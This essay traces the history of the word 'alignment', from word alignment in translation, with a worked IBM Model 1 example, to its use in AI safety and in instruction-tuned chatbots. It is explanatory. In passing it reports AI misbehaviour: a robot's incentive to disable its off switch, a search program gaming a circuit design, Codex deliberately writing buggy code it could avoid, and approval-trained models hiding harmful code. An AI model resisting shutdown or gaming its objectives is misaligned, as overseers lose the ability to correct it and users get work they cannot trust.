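# How the word "alignment" spread across machine learning, and what the spread obscures

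## What did "alignment" mean before it was about AI and human values?

In machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn tasks from examples, "alignment" has several meanings. The best known is the effort to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems act in accordance with human values or intentions. This meaning belongs to AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Other researchers use the word for training a chatbot to follow instructions, matching pictures to captions, or correcting a model's facts. Linguists call a word with several related meanings polysemous. "Alignment" was already a technical term in computing, and had been one for longer in other fields, before anyone applied it to AI and human values.

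Most current uses of "alignment" concern language models. A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each word that might come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey for governments, describes how developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the developer trains the model on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. The result is a base model, which is good at continuing text but poor at following instructions. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specific dataset, such as radiology images. Post-training is all training after pretraining, including fine-tuning and methods that reward the model for outputs people like.

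Two research groups ran much the same comparison but used "aligned" in opposite ways. Each tested whether base models or their post-trained versions better predicted people's choices in behavioural experiments. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, call every post-trained model "aligned". Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, report that post-trained models are "less aligned than their corresponding base models".

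Shapira and colleagues used 10,050 human decisions from games that run over many rounds, such as bargaining over a sum of money or the repeated prisoner's dilemma. For each decision, they took the probability that a model gave to "accept" as against "reject" and correlated it with what the person did. Base models predicted people better than their aligned counterparts in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. Binz and colleagues used transcripts from experiments with 208,021 participants and measured how probable each model made the participants' actual responses. Post-trained models again did worse, by a small margin on average, and the gap grew from one generation of the Qwen models to the next. On long games, at least, the two groups describe the same finding differently. Shapira and colleagues conclude that alignment makes models worse at predicting people in such games, while Binz and colleagues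 conclude that post-training makes models less aligned.

Binz and colleagues explain in a footnote that by "alignment" they mean "behavioral alignment", the similarity between what models and humans do, and that safety researchers mean something else. Yet in their discussion they describe a loss of behavioral alignment as a form of the "alignment tax", a phrase for the abilities a model loses in post-training, which uses the word in the safety researchers' sense.

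The vocabulary also obscures a real disagreement. Binz and colleagues found the loss in every domain they examined, while Shapira and colleagues found the reverse in simpler settings, where post-trained models won by 4.1 to 1 on single-round games and by 2.2 to 1 on lottery choices. Different data and metrics may explain part of the disagreement, since overconfidence lowers a model's likelihood score much more than its correlation score.

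A reader can make sense of any use of "alignment" by asking what is being aligned and what it is being aligned to. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) pose these questions in *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*. They observe that alignment is a relation between two things, then separate three rival ideals of AI alignment. Shapira and colleagues use the word for aligning a model's output to what human raters approve of, while Binz and colleagues use it for aligning a model's predictions to the record of what people did.

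"Humans" is too vague an answer to the second question, as Yuan, Lin and colleagues show in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026). They separate the answers people prefer to receive from the answers people give. Suppose a model already gives each possible answer exactly as often as people do. Preference training then multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that rises with how much people like it, and rescales the results to add up to one. Unless people like all the answers equally, the model no longer matches what people write. Yuan, Lin and colleagues call the distance between the model's answers and people's the "Turing-test gap", after Alan Turing's proposal to test whether a judge can tell a machine's replies from a person's.

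They tested this on two models and two collections of answers that people had written and voted on. Some training runs gave extra weight to the popular answers and others to the unpopular ones. Both made unseen human answers less probable than equal weighting did. Assigning the same weights at random also did this, which suggests that uneven weighting itself is the cause. Preference training could in principle bring a model that starts far from human behaviour closer to it, but only if people's preferences happened to correct exactly the ways the model differed. Yuan and colleagues found no consistent sign of this in three preference datasets.

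### Linking the elements of two sets

All of these targets concern people, which is fairly new. Xiao and Zhu (2026) explain in *Foundations of Large Language Models* that in older research on language processing, alignment typically meant linking corresponding elements of two sets, such as the words of a Chinese sentence and its English translation.

The classic treatment is *The Mathematics of Statistical Machine Translation* (1993), by Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues at IBM. They wanted a computer to learn translation from the proceedings of the Canadian Parliament, which exist in both English and French. Other researchers had already found ways to match each sentence with its translation, using little more than sentence length, so the next step was to match the words. Brown and colleagues define an alignment as an object that indicates, for each French word, the English word it arose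 from. In their example, "And the program has been implemented" is paired with "Le programme a été mis en application". The word "implemented" links to three French words, "mis en application", and "And" links to none.

Nobody had marked these links in the parliamentary record, and a computer cannot try every possibility, because a sentence of *l* English words and its translation of *m* French words have 2 to the power *lm* possible alignments. The researchers could have worked out the links from a dictionary, or built a dictionary by counting which words were linked, but they had neither. So they guessed a dictionary, used it to estimate the links, used the links to improve the dictionary, and repeated the last two steps. Statisticians call this procedure expectation-maximization.

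The simplest version, IBM Model 1, ignores word order. Its dictionary is a table of translation probabilities, in which *t*(das given the) stands for the probability that the English word "the" produces the German word "das". Two sentence pairs are enough to see it work:

- the house / das Haus
- the book / das Buch

There are three German words, so the dictionary starts with a probability of 1/3 for each of them given any English word. The first step is to ask where each German word came from. In the first pair, "das" could have come from "the" or from "house". The share that goes to "the" is its own translation probability divided by the sum for both candidates:

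*t*(das given the) ÷ [*t*(das given the) + *t*(das given house)] = 1/3 ÷ (1/3 + 1/3) = 1/2

Every other link also gets a half, because all the dictionary entries are still equal. The second step is to add up the shares. "The" gets half of "das" from each pair, which makes 1, plus half of "Haus" and half of "Buch", for a total of 2. The new probability of "das" given "the" is therefore 1/2, and "Haus" and "Buch" get 1/4 each. "House" occurs in only one pair and gets half of "das" and half of "Haus", so each now has a probability of 1/2 given "house". In the same way, "das" and "Buch" each have a probability of 1/2 given "book".

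In the second round, the candidates are no longer equally likely. "Haus" has a probability of 1/4 given "the" and 1/2 given "house", so "the" gets a share of 1/4 ÷ (1/4 + 1/2) = 1/3. The same holds for "Buch". "Das" still splits evenly, since its probability is 1/2 given either candidate. The total for "the" is therefore 1 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 5/3, of which "das" contributes 1, so the probability of "das" given "the" becomes 1 ÷ 5/3 = 0.6.

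| Round | German word | Share to "the" in the first pair | Share to "the" in the second pair | Sum | New probability given "the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | das | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | Haus | 1/2 | – | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 1 | Buch | – | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | das | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 3/5 |
| 2 | Haus | 1/3 | – | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| 2 | Buch | – | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/5 |

A third round gives 9/13, about 0.69, and further rounds bring the figure closer to 1. The program starts with no grammar or bilingual dictionary. The figure rises because "das" appears alongside "the" twice, and because the program gradually matches "Haus" and "Buch" with "house" and "book" instead of "the".

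The full model of Brown and colleagues also adds an empty word to every English sentence, to account for French words that have no counterpart in the English. With the empty word, the probability of "das" given "the" is still 0.5 after one round but 4/7, about 0.57, after two. *Model 1 EM example*, a set of teaching notes, leaves the empty word out and adds a third pair, "a book / ein Buch". The notes also distinguish two probabilities that students tend to confuse. After one round, the probability of "Buch" given "book" in the dictionary is 0.5. The probability that the two words are linked in the sentence "the book" is 2/3, because "the" is the only other word there that "Buch" could be linked to.

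Model 1 often produces poor alignments on real text. Brown and colleagues built four more models that take account of word positions and of how many French words an English word tends to produce. All five models use the same idea of alignment, in which the words of one sentence are aligned to the words of another. Neither sentence is a standard for the other, and a bad alignment is a mistake about which words correspond.

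Other fields use the word in much the same way. Biologists align two DNA or protein sequences by lining them up position by position, leaving gaps where one has gained or lost a piece. Ontology alignment matches concepts in one formal vocabulary to concepts in another, such as "author" to "writer". Machine learning researchers align distributions by adjusting how a program represents two datasets until the statistics of the two match, so that what the program learned on one carries over to the other. Researchers later used the word for matching images to text as well.

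Word alignment changed form in 2014. Until then, neural translation programs had compressed the whole source sentence into one fixed-length list of numbers, and they did badly on long sentences. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) let the program look back at the source each time it produced a word. A small network, called the "alignment model", scores how well each source position fits the next word. The program turns the scores into weights that add up to one and uses them to take a weighted average of the source.

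"Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate" uses the term "soft alignment" because each translated word can draw on several source words at once. Its example is "the man", which becomes "l'homme" in French. A hard link from "the" to "l'" doesn't help the program choose between "le", "la", "les" and "l'", because that choice depends on the next word. A soft alignment lets the program use "the" and "man" together. On a standard English-to-French test, the paper's program scored 26.75 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, compared with 17.82 for the older design trained on the same data.

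Bahdanau and colleagues also called their device "a mechanism of attention", and that name lasted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that most leading AI models now use the transformer, a network design that relies on attention. The models that researchers now try to align with human wishes therefore use a close relative of word alignment.

### People, games and offices

Outside computing, the word has long described people. In July 2025 the linguist Mark Liberman received an email inviting papers for an "AI alignment" track at AAAI-26, a large AI conference. He responded on the blog Language Log with *Alignment*, which sets the invitation beside Aligning Research to Impact Autism, a research programme he had advised, and counts how often scholars use the word. His readers added everyday uses, such as garages aligning wheels. One reader who works in the technology industry had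 raised a concern with a manager, who replied, "I am totally aligned with you", which in an office means little more than "I agree".

Liberman suspected that Dungeons & Dragons had helped the word spread. When the role-playing game appeared in 1974, players chose a lawful, neutral or chaotic "alignment" for each character. In 1976 Gary Gygax added a second axis, from good to evil, which made nine combinations possible. A tyrant can be lawful and evil, and Robin Hood is chaotic and good. According to another reader of the blog, the term came from Chainmail, an earlier game of large battles, where a creature's alignment determined whether it would fight for Law or for Chaos. The word has a similar moral flavour in the game and in AI. But every character in the game has an alignment, even the evil ones, whereas people who worry about AI treat alignment as something a system can lack.

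A few days later Liberman found a closer match in sociology, which he described in Language Log's *Interpersonal and socio-cultural alignment*. In "Aligning actions" (1976), Randall Stokes and John Hewitt studied what people say when a social situation goes wrong, such as apologies, disclaimers and accounts of their motives. They gave alignment two senses. In the first, people fit their actions to each other's so they can do something together. In the second, which mattered more to Stokes and Hewitt, people deal with a gap between what someone does and what the surrounding culture expects. Liberman thought the second sense was exactly what people discussing AI now mean by the word, "or so it seems to me".

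Both uses concern aligning conduct with a set of human norms, but "exactly" overstates the resemblance. Stokes and Hewitt's aligning actions are mostly talk, often by the person whose conduct is in question. Someone who apologises for arriving late, for example, repairs the relation between conduct and culture without changing the conduct. AI developers want to change the conduct itself, and they do so from outside, by training.

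Nobody has shown that the AI sense came from any of these social senses. Liberman looked for a link through Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI who gave a talk on "the AI alignment problem" in 2016. The published transcript has no bibliography and does not cite the sociologists, and a quick scan of Yudkowsky's other publications found no reference to them. On Language Log, Liberman could only presume that Yudkowsky regarded "alignment" as a normal part of intellectual vocabulary. Liberman was also unsure how the sociologists' term relates to the one in Dungeons & Dragons.

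## How did "alignment" become the name of a problem in AI safety?

The phrase "value alignment" appeared in the computer science literature twelve years before people who worried about advanced AI adopted it. Shapiro and Shachter (2002), in *User-agent value alignment*, began with the principal-agent problem, which economists use to study delegation without trust. For example, a shareholder (the principal) depends on a manager (the agent) whose aims differ, and looks for incentives that will make the manager serve the shareholder's aims anyway. Shapiro and Shachter made the principal a user and the agent a machine that can sense and do only certain things. The user and the machine describe the task in different terms, so the user may care about something the machine can't detect. The paper identifies conditions that must hold before the user can trust the machine, and proves that it is always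 possible to create them.

The 2002 paper was about ordinary machines. It appeared in AAAI's *Safe Learning Agents*, a symposium collection that also covers driver assistance in cars and safe learning in primates. Two years later, a paper at another AAAI symposium described "aligning agent held objective functions with human utility" and argued that poor communication of the user's interests kept autonomous systems out of use. Neither paper made the phrase popular. A tally made after 2020 found 18 citations of the 2002 paper, and nobody has produced a document that connects it to the later writers.

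Those writers had other names for their subject. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) traces the writers back to 2000, when Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2012. Yudkowsky wrote about "Friendly AI", meaning AI that is benevolent and on the whole benefits humanity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom preferred "the control problem" in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines far more intelligent than people. He also borrowed the idea of a principal-agent problem from economics. A project to build such a machine has one between its sponsors and its developers, and another, the control problem, between the people running the project and the machine.

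### Autumn 2014

On 14 November 2014 the website Edge published *The Myth Of AI*, an essay by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014). Lanier argued that fear of machines taking over was a kind of religion that hid real harms, such as the failure to pay the human translators whose work translation programs depend on. Stuart Russell, a professor at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, replied later that month. The Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's centre at Oxford, reproduced the main passages on its site.

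Russell worried that machines would become very good at making decisions. Such a machine ranks outcomes by a utility function, which a human designer supplies and which "may not be perfectly aligned with the values of the human race". Russell explained why even a small mismatch can do great damage. If a system optimises a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. Suppose a delivery van's software scores routes by arrival time alone. Driving faster past a school saves a few seconds, and speed there doesn't enter the score, so the software chooses the van's top speed. Russell compared the problem to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

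As a remedy, Russell proposed AI that is "provably aligned with human values". He called the task "the value alignment problem" and said that people would have to solve it "even for relatively unintelligent AI systems" that work among humans. In an essay for Edge, he mentioned problems that might end the species, but said a "much more immediate reason" for the research was that household robots and self-driving cars would need to share many human values.

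Russell's slides for *AI: The Story So Far* give a clearer idea of what this research might involve. The robot's only objective is to realise human values, but it is initially uncertain what they are and learns about them mainly from what people do. Russell argued that this uncertainty removes a robot's usual reason to disable its off switch. For example, a robot might estimate that an action has a 70% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 30% chance of being worth −15. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits, and the owner knows which case is true, the owner will allow the good action and stop the bad one. Waiting is then worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 on average, so the robot does best to leave the switch alone.

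The argument works only if the owner has decent judgment. If the owner tossed a coin to decide whether to press the switch, the value of waiting would fall to 1.25, and the robot would do better to act at once. Russell acknowledges this difficulty in his slides, where he describes humans as irrational, inconsistent and weak-willed.

MIRI was changing its vocabulary in the same weeks. According to Rob Bensinger, who worked there, drafts of its research agenda still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October 2014 and had switched to "aligned AI" by 20 November. MIRI announced the finished agenda on 23 December in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). The agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), calls a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals".

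Most of the agenda concerns the word "reliably". Highly reliable designs take up about six pages, compared with about one for learning what humans value. Soares and Fallenstein ask how to build an agent that pursues the goals it is given, how to specify beneficial goals, and how to make the agent cooperate when its programmers correct their mistakes. They illustrate the first difficulty with a search program meant to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program instead turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio, which picked up signals from nearby computers. Testing the design in a simulation without those computers would not have revealed the trick.

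That balance fits Bensinger's account of why MIRI dropped the word "value" and spoke of "AI alignment". The institute didn't want people to mistake the problem of learning values for the whole problem. Bensinger also found "value alignment" confusing, because it can suggest that humans and machines each have values that need to be reconciled.

### Who coined the name

Bensinger recalls that Russell suggested the term to MIRI in 2014, before anyone used it publicly. Arbital, an online encyclopedia for which Yudkowsky wrote many of the articles on AI, also credits Russell with coining "value alignment problem". But a forum commenter who hosted Russell at an event asked him about this and reported that he denied coining the name. The commenter traced the idea, though not the name, to Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics. Russell's slides quote Wiener's 1960 warning that people had better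 be sure the purpose they put into a machine is "the purpose which we really desire".

These accounts are all recollections or reports of conversations, but they conflict less than they seem to. Russell could have suggested a term to MIRI without having invented it. "Value alignment" had been in print since 2002, so nobody coined it in 2014. MIRI's drafts had switched terms within six days after Lanier's essay came out, so MIRI is unlikely to have simply picked the word up from Russell's public comment. A private suggestion fits better, as does a gradual shift in ordinary English, since MIRI's earlier drafts already had phrases such as "reliably aligned with the intentions of its programmers".

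MIRI's researchers publicly treated Russell as an authority for the word. In a MIRI paper on machine learning, Taylor et al. (2016) quote his sentence about utility functions and the values of the human race as a statement of the technical obstacle. Russell was less attached to the term. He later wrote of "provably beneficial AI", and the subtitle of his 2019 book *Human Compatible* refers to "the problem of control".

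### From "control" to "alignment"

Yudkowsky's 2016 talk on "the AI alignment problem" never defines alignment. Its main message, stated on a slide, is that it will probably be technically difficult to "point AIs in an intuitively intended direction". Arbital uses the same image to explain its objections to other names for the problem. "Control" can sound adversarial, as if a rocket were already heading the wrong way and someone had to wrestle with it. "Safety" suggests an extra feature, but Arbital sees pointing the machine in the right direction as part of building it, just as engineers have no separate theory of bridge safety for making bridges that stay up.

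Paul Christiano, who later ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI, was among those who switched from "AI control" to "alignment", though sources disagree about when. One history of the term, compiled by a forum participant, dates his use of "alignment" to 2016, while Christiano gives 2017. In February 2016, the Alignment Forum's page about his blog, *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, still used the older term. That November, *Handling destructive technology* (Christiano, 2016) did too. Library records now list that post under "AI Alignment", but this is the name the blog took later.

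Another post, written five days later, explains much of the disagreement. The title of Christiano (2016), *AI "safety" vs "control" vs "alignment"*, treats the three words as names for different things. Christiano later explained that in 2016 he used "the alignment problem" to mean building AI that shares human preferences, including finding out what those preferences are. He called his own problem "control". In 2017 he used "alignment" to name something else.

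Christiano changed his usage during an email discussion among about a dozen people who often used the term. Bensinger proposed "AI alignment" as a synonym for Bostrom's control problem, then clarified that he meant only the principal-agent problem between people and the AI. Christiano had no strong feelings about terminology and went along with the others. His new usage left out containment, which "control" had included. Locking a hostile machine in a secure box is an attempt to control it, but does nothing to align it.

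The name then spread quickly. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Berkeley, began the Alignment Newsletter in April 2018, and the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion, took its name in July. Wikipedia's editors renamed their material on "motivation control" to "alignment" in April 2020. That October, Brian Christian published *The Alignment Problem*, a book for general readers. It covered biased criminal risk scores and prejudices in language software as well as the training of robots, which gave the public a much wider sense of the word than MIRI's agenda had.

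The forum participant who compiled the history concluded that nearly every current use of "AI alignment" comes at least partly from MIRI. The order of events supports this within AI safety, because the forum, the newsletter and several company teams all came later and shared members with MIRI's circle. It is weaker evidence about people who took the word from Russell or from Christian's book, and it is irrelevant to researchers who align sentences or images.

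### Four definitions and one mistake

By 2018 at least four definitions were in use among people who read one another's work. Russell's compares a machine's objective with humanity's values. MIRI's concerns whether a smarter-than-human system reliably pursues beneficial goals. Arbital's covers a whole field of research on how to develop advanced AI systems such that "running them produces good outcomes in the real world". Under Christiano's, published in April 2018, an AI, A, is aligned with its operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do".

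Christiano's definition is about motives. An aligned assistant may misunderstand an instruction or fail to foresee a side effect, and teaching it more makes it a better assistant without making it more aligned. In his example, an AI buys apples because it believes its operator likes them, when the operator prefers oranges. The AI is aligned because it is trying to get what the operator wants. Philosophers would say that it wants "what H wants" (H is the operator) under that description (*de dicto*), but is wrong about the particular thing to get (*de re*). By the time of an interview with Daniel Filan (2021), Christiano was calling this "intent alignment".

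The definitions differ on a system that means well but gets something wrong. For example, a smarter-than-human AI might manage a reservoir for a water authority and try to do what the authority wants. One year the crops fail. The AI may have misjudged the weather, or it may have misjudged people and emptied the reservoir in spring because it thought they cared only about the early harvest.

| Definition | What is aligned | To what | It misjudged the weather | It misjudged what people want |
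|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell, 2014 | The machine's objective | The values of the human race | Aligned | Misaligned |
| MIRI, 2014 | A smarter-than-human system | Beneficial goals, pursued reliably | Depends how strictly one reads "reliably" | Misaligned, if the early harvest counts as its goal |
| Arbital | Advanced AI as a whole | Good outcomes in the real world | A failure the field should prevent | A failure the field should prevent |
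| Christiano, 2018 | What the AI is trying to do | What its operator wants | Aligned | Aligned |

The entries for MIRI are uncertain because its one-sentence definition is short. Christiano considered that definition "basically the same" as his own, and perhaps slightly weaker, since doing what the user wants is only one beneficial goal. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who often wrote on these questions, thought MIRI had meant something broader. The institute had replaced "Friendly AI" with "alignment", apparently as a synonym, and making an AI friendly had included working out what people really value.

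Shah welcomed Christiano's definition because it divides the work into making an AI that tries to do what people want and making it competent enough to succeed. An AI with good motives will still make mistakes, but Shah thought it much less likely to cause human extinction. Dai accepted the division but objected to what it seemed to imply about priorities. A well-meaning AI might give people so much power so quickly that their moral judgment could not keep up, or sincerely offer them philosophical arguments that were persuasive but wrong. Christiano's definition excludes these dangers from alignment, and Dai feared that people would therefore take them less seriously. Christiano conceded part of the point, withdrawing a remark that the excluded problems were less urgent and agreeing that nobody should use a definition to settle priorities.

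In one test case on Christiano's list, someone credibly threatens to blow up the world unless an AI hands over resources, and the AI gives in, although its operators would on reflection have wanted it to refuse. Christiano did not consider this an alignment problem, because people would face such threats with or without AI. Another participant, who did not dispute what the AI had done, considered this and every other case on the list alignment failures.

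Christiano has not always kept to the narrow sense either. In *AI alignment topics*, a call for funding applications that Dai dated to 2017, he used "AI alignment" to mean building systems that "robustly advance human interests". An AI that lost the harvest through bad forecasting would probably not meet that standard.

### Aligned to what, exactly?

People who agree that an AI should do what somebody wants can still mean different things by "wants". In 2020 Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, distinguished six possible targets for alignment. Suppose a man with a fever tells his AI assistant to book the cheapest flight to a meeting tomorrow.

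- Instructions: the assistant books the cheapest flight, which leaves at four in the morning and has three changes.
- Intentions: it sees that he meant a cheap flight that gets him there on time, and books that.
- Revealed preferences: it goes by his past behaviour, and since he always ends up paying more for a direct flight, it books one.
- Ideal preferences: it works out what he would choose if he were rational and well informed. There is a faster train that he doesn't know about, so it books the train.
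- Interests: it considers what is good for him, and tries to keep him at home.
- Values: it asks what is morally right, which brings in the passengers he might infect.

Each target has a drawback that makes the next look better. Instructions leave out what everyone takes for granted, as Midas's wish did. People's intentions can rest on false beliefs, and their behaviour reveals bad habits as well as preferences. But each step gives the assistant more room to overrule the man. An assistant that pursues his interests has to decide what a good life is, and one that pursues moral values has to decide whose morality to follow. Gabriel concluded that the task was to find principles for AI that people could all accept as fair despite their deep moral disagreements, without first establishing which moral theory is true.

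The list also shows how soon the question involves people other than the user. *Value Alignment* (Hu, 2026), a lecture for a Stanford course, starts with what "we" really want an AI to do and separates intentions, preferences and best interests. It then points out that all three leave out everyone except the user, and adds another interpretation, in which an aligned AI does what is morally right.

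Researchers had for some time given different answers about whose values an aligned system should follow. Duck of Minerva's *The Value Alignment Problem's Problem* (2017) reports that people in AI, when pressed on what they meant by a value-aligned system, typically said "the user's values". Russell had written of the values of the human race, but he did not mean one official list. When Noema's *Human-Compatible AI* raised the objection that no such list exists, he answered that nobody he knew in the field wanted to put one into a machine. Burden and colleagues leave the question open, defining a system as aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular entity, whether a person, an institution or all of humanity.

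LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that we should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what trade-offs. LaCroix draws on the economics of principals and agents, as Shapiro and Shachter had earlier. They considered one user and one machine, whereas LaCroix treats alignment as a question of governance, in which a system aligned for one party may not be aligned for another.

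### Was there ever a pure meaning?

Christiano wrote that "there was no time" when alignment meant only that AI doesn't kill everyone. He was rejecting a common complaint that the word had this meaning until companies diluted it by applying it to the behaviour of their products. Aligning a machine with the values of the human race requires much more than not killing everyone, and so does making it reliably pursue beneficial goals. Bostrom's control problem is similarly broad, covering any harm that a superintelligence does to the interests of the project that built it.

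Christiano was most critical of the broadest definition, which counts whatever makes advanced AI turn out well as alignment. Under that definition, almost everyone who works on AI can claim to be doing alignment, including people in AI ethics and people who simply make systems more capable. Defining a field as "whatever really actually matters" invites arguments about what matters, and Christiano thought researchers who did so could hardly complain when others used the word loosely. He blamed the problem on "a community being bad at defining and using terms" rather than on outsiders corrupting a pure term.

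The commenter he was answering replied that Bostrom's definition may mention only harm to a project's interests, but the surrounding chapter is plainly about existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or its long-term future. Nobody reading the chapter, the commenter said, would think of gender bias. The commenter no longer claimed that "AI alignment" had ever referred exclusively to existential risk, only that talk of it on LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion took place, had "usually primarily been about existential risk".

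The early documents mostly support Christiano on the definitions. The 2002 paper concerns a user and a device of limited abilities, and Russell's first public statement of the problem includes unintelligent machines. The commenter has a good case about what motivated people. MIRI's definition applies only to systems smarter than humans, and its agenda opens with the danger that such systems would compete with humanity for resources. Christiano's own funding call, though broadly worded, was aimed at existential risk. Someone who learned the word on LessWrong in 2016 would reasonably have associated it with extinction, even though no definition then in use limited it to that. Bensinger defended the term in the discussion of *Don't call it AI alignment*, one of several later proposals to rename the field, but admitted that it conflicted with both Russell's sense and Christiano's.

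The two also disagreed about language models. The commenter thought that getting GPT, OpenAI's language model, to understand and follow instructions better was work on capability and had nothing to do with alignment, and he expected most people on the forum, apart from those at the AI companies, to agree. Christiano replied that teaching a model to understand an instruction improves its capability, though some people would call that alignment as well. He would use the word for training a model to comply with an instruction it already understands.

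## How did training chatbots to follow instructions come to be called alignment?

In 2021, researchers at OpenAI built an experiment around a distinction much like Christiano's. They had trained a GPT model further on public Python code to make Codex, a version of which powered the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) reported that when a programmer's code contained subtle mistakes, Codex tended to add more of them, even though it could write better code. They called this an alignment failure. They informally defined a system as misaligned if people want it to do some task and it is "capable" of the task but "chooses" not to, whereas a system that lacks the ability is "just incompetent".

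The quotation marks around "chooses" are theirs. Chen and colleagues started from intent alignment, Christiano's idea of an AI that tries to do what its operator wants, but they found it unclear whether a language model has intentions at all. In their view, "trying to continue the text" describes Codex better than "trying to help". So they replaced intentions with two conditions that an experimenter can look into. Suppose Codex writes B when the user would prefer A. It is misaligned if:

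- it is capable of writing A, and
- it is capable of telling situations where the user wants A from situations where the user wants B.

Here, a model counts as "capable" of a task if someone can get it to do the task with a better prompt, or with further training on much less data than pretraining used. It also counts if it succeeds at another task that requires the first one.

Chen and colleagues took 158 short programming problems and wrote subtly wrong solutions to 30 of them, with slips such as counting one step too far. They then asked Codex to solve problems, each preceded by three correct solutions to other problems, three buggy ones or none. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy solutions, and the gap grew with model size. Instructing it to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little.

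The runs with correct examples are good evidence for the first condition, since they show Codex writing better code. The evidence for the second is weaker, because Chen and colleagues assumed that they could easily train Codex to recognise the instruction to write correct code, but did not do so. They also considered a rival explanation, that Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples because such examples were unfamiliar. They thought this unlikely, because the public code Codex was trained on is full of such bugs.

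"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" studies misalignment because it expects the problem to persist or get worse as models improve. It warns that a highly capable model trained on users' approval might write code that looks good even on careful inspection but does something harmful. It also expects alignment to be useful immediately, because a fully aligned Codex would be a "significantly more helpful coding assistant". From the start, therefore, "alignment" meant both preventing a long-term danger and improving a product.

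### Helpful, honest and harmless

In December 2021 Anthropic, a company that former OpenAI employees had founded that year, published a second definition. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) call an AI "aligned" if it is "helpful, honest, and harmless". Four of them, Jared Kaplan, Nicholas Joseph, Dario Amodei and Sam McCandlish, had also worked on the Codex paper. The Codex test identifies particular failures, whereas the new definition lists the qualities of a good assistant. Such an assistant attempts the task and asks for details it needs. It gives accurate information, is right 80% of the time when it claims to be 80% confident, and politely refuses to help build a bomb.

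Askell and colleagues chose the words "helpful", "honest" and "harmless" because they are memorable and seem to capture most of what people want from an aligned AI. They also thought a broad definition would make alignment easier to measure, since an examiner could ask the system any kind of question. Earlier researchers had good reason to study alignment only in theory or in specialised systems, because no capable general-purpose AI existed. Now that one did, Askell and colleagues wanted to tackle the problem directly.

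"A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment" defines an aligned assistant as "helpful, honest, and harmless", but its appendix describes alignment more abstractly, as the degree of overlap between the ways two agents rank outcomes. In this sense, an assistant whose only desire is to see its user's desires satisfied is maximally aligned with the user, even if it fails through a false belief or a lack of ability. A well-meaning assistant that gets its facts wrong may therefore be perfectly aligned by the appendix's description but fall short on honesty under the three-word definition. That definition mixes competence with alignment, which the appendix and the Codex paper keep separate.

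The appendix also leaves open whom an AI should be aligned with. Askell and colleagues thought it very likely that no AI could be maximally aligned with two people at once, because their wishes will conflict somewhere. For example, an assistant that refuses to help someone build a bomb is less aligned with that person but more aligned with everyone nearby.

The first method Askell and colleagues tried involved no training. They wrote 14 imaginary conversations, about 4,600 words in total, in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate, and put these in front of whatever the user typed. They then tested whether models favoured the better answer in each of about 200 pairs they had written. The conversations raised the scores, especially for larger models. But the researchers "did not put effort into separating alignment from capabilities", and larger models did somewhat better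 even without the conversations, so a higher score could mean that a model was better disposed towards its users or only that it knew more. The models scored best on honesty, which the researchers found "a bit ironic", because the same models made things up when people talked to them.

### A "more aligned" product

The word reached OpenAI's customers on 27 January 2022, when *Aligning language models to follow instructions* announced that the company had trained its language model GPT-3 to follow instructions, to make it "safer, more helpful, and more aligned". The resulting models, InstructGPT, became the default on OpenAI's service for developers. OpenAI said this was the first time it had applied its alignment research to a product. One model could now be called more aligned than another, although OpenAI added that InstructGPT was "far from fully aligned".

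In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, explained the improvement using the example of asking a model to describe the Moon landing to a six-year-old. GPT-3 might respond with the theories of gravity and relativity, because it predicts what would come next on a random web page. InstructGPT's answer began, "People went to the Moon, and they took pictures of what they saw".

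The research paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), followed in March. It argues that a language model's training objective is "misaligned" because developers train the model to predict the next word on a web page, while users want it to follow their instructions helpfully and safely. The paper acknowledges that the definition of alignment "has historically been a vague and confusing topic". Its general aim is a model that acts on the user's intentions, and for practical purposes it uses helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness as criteria.

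The InstructGPT paper lists Christiano and Askell as co-authors, so people who had helped define alignment as a research problem also helped apply the word to a product. They did so before the public had heard of chatbots like ChatGPT, which OpenAI released ten months after InstructGPT.

### How the training works

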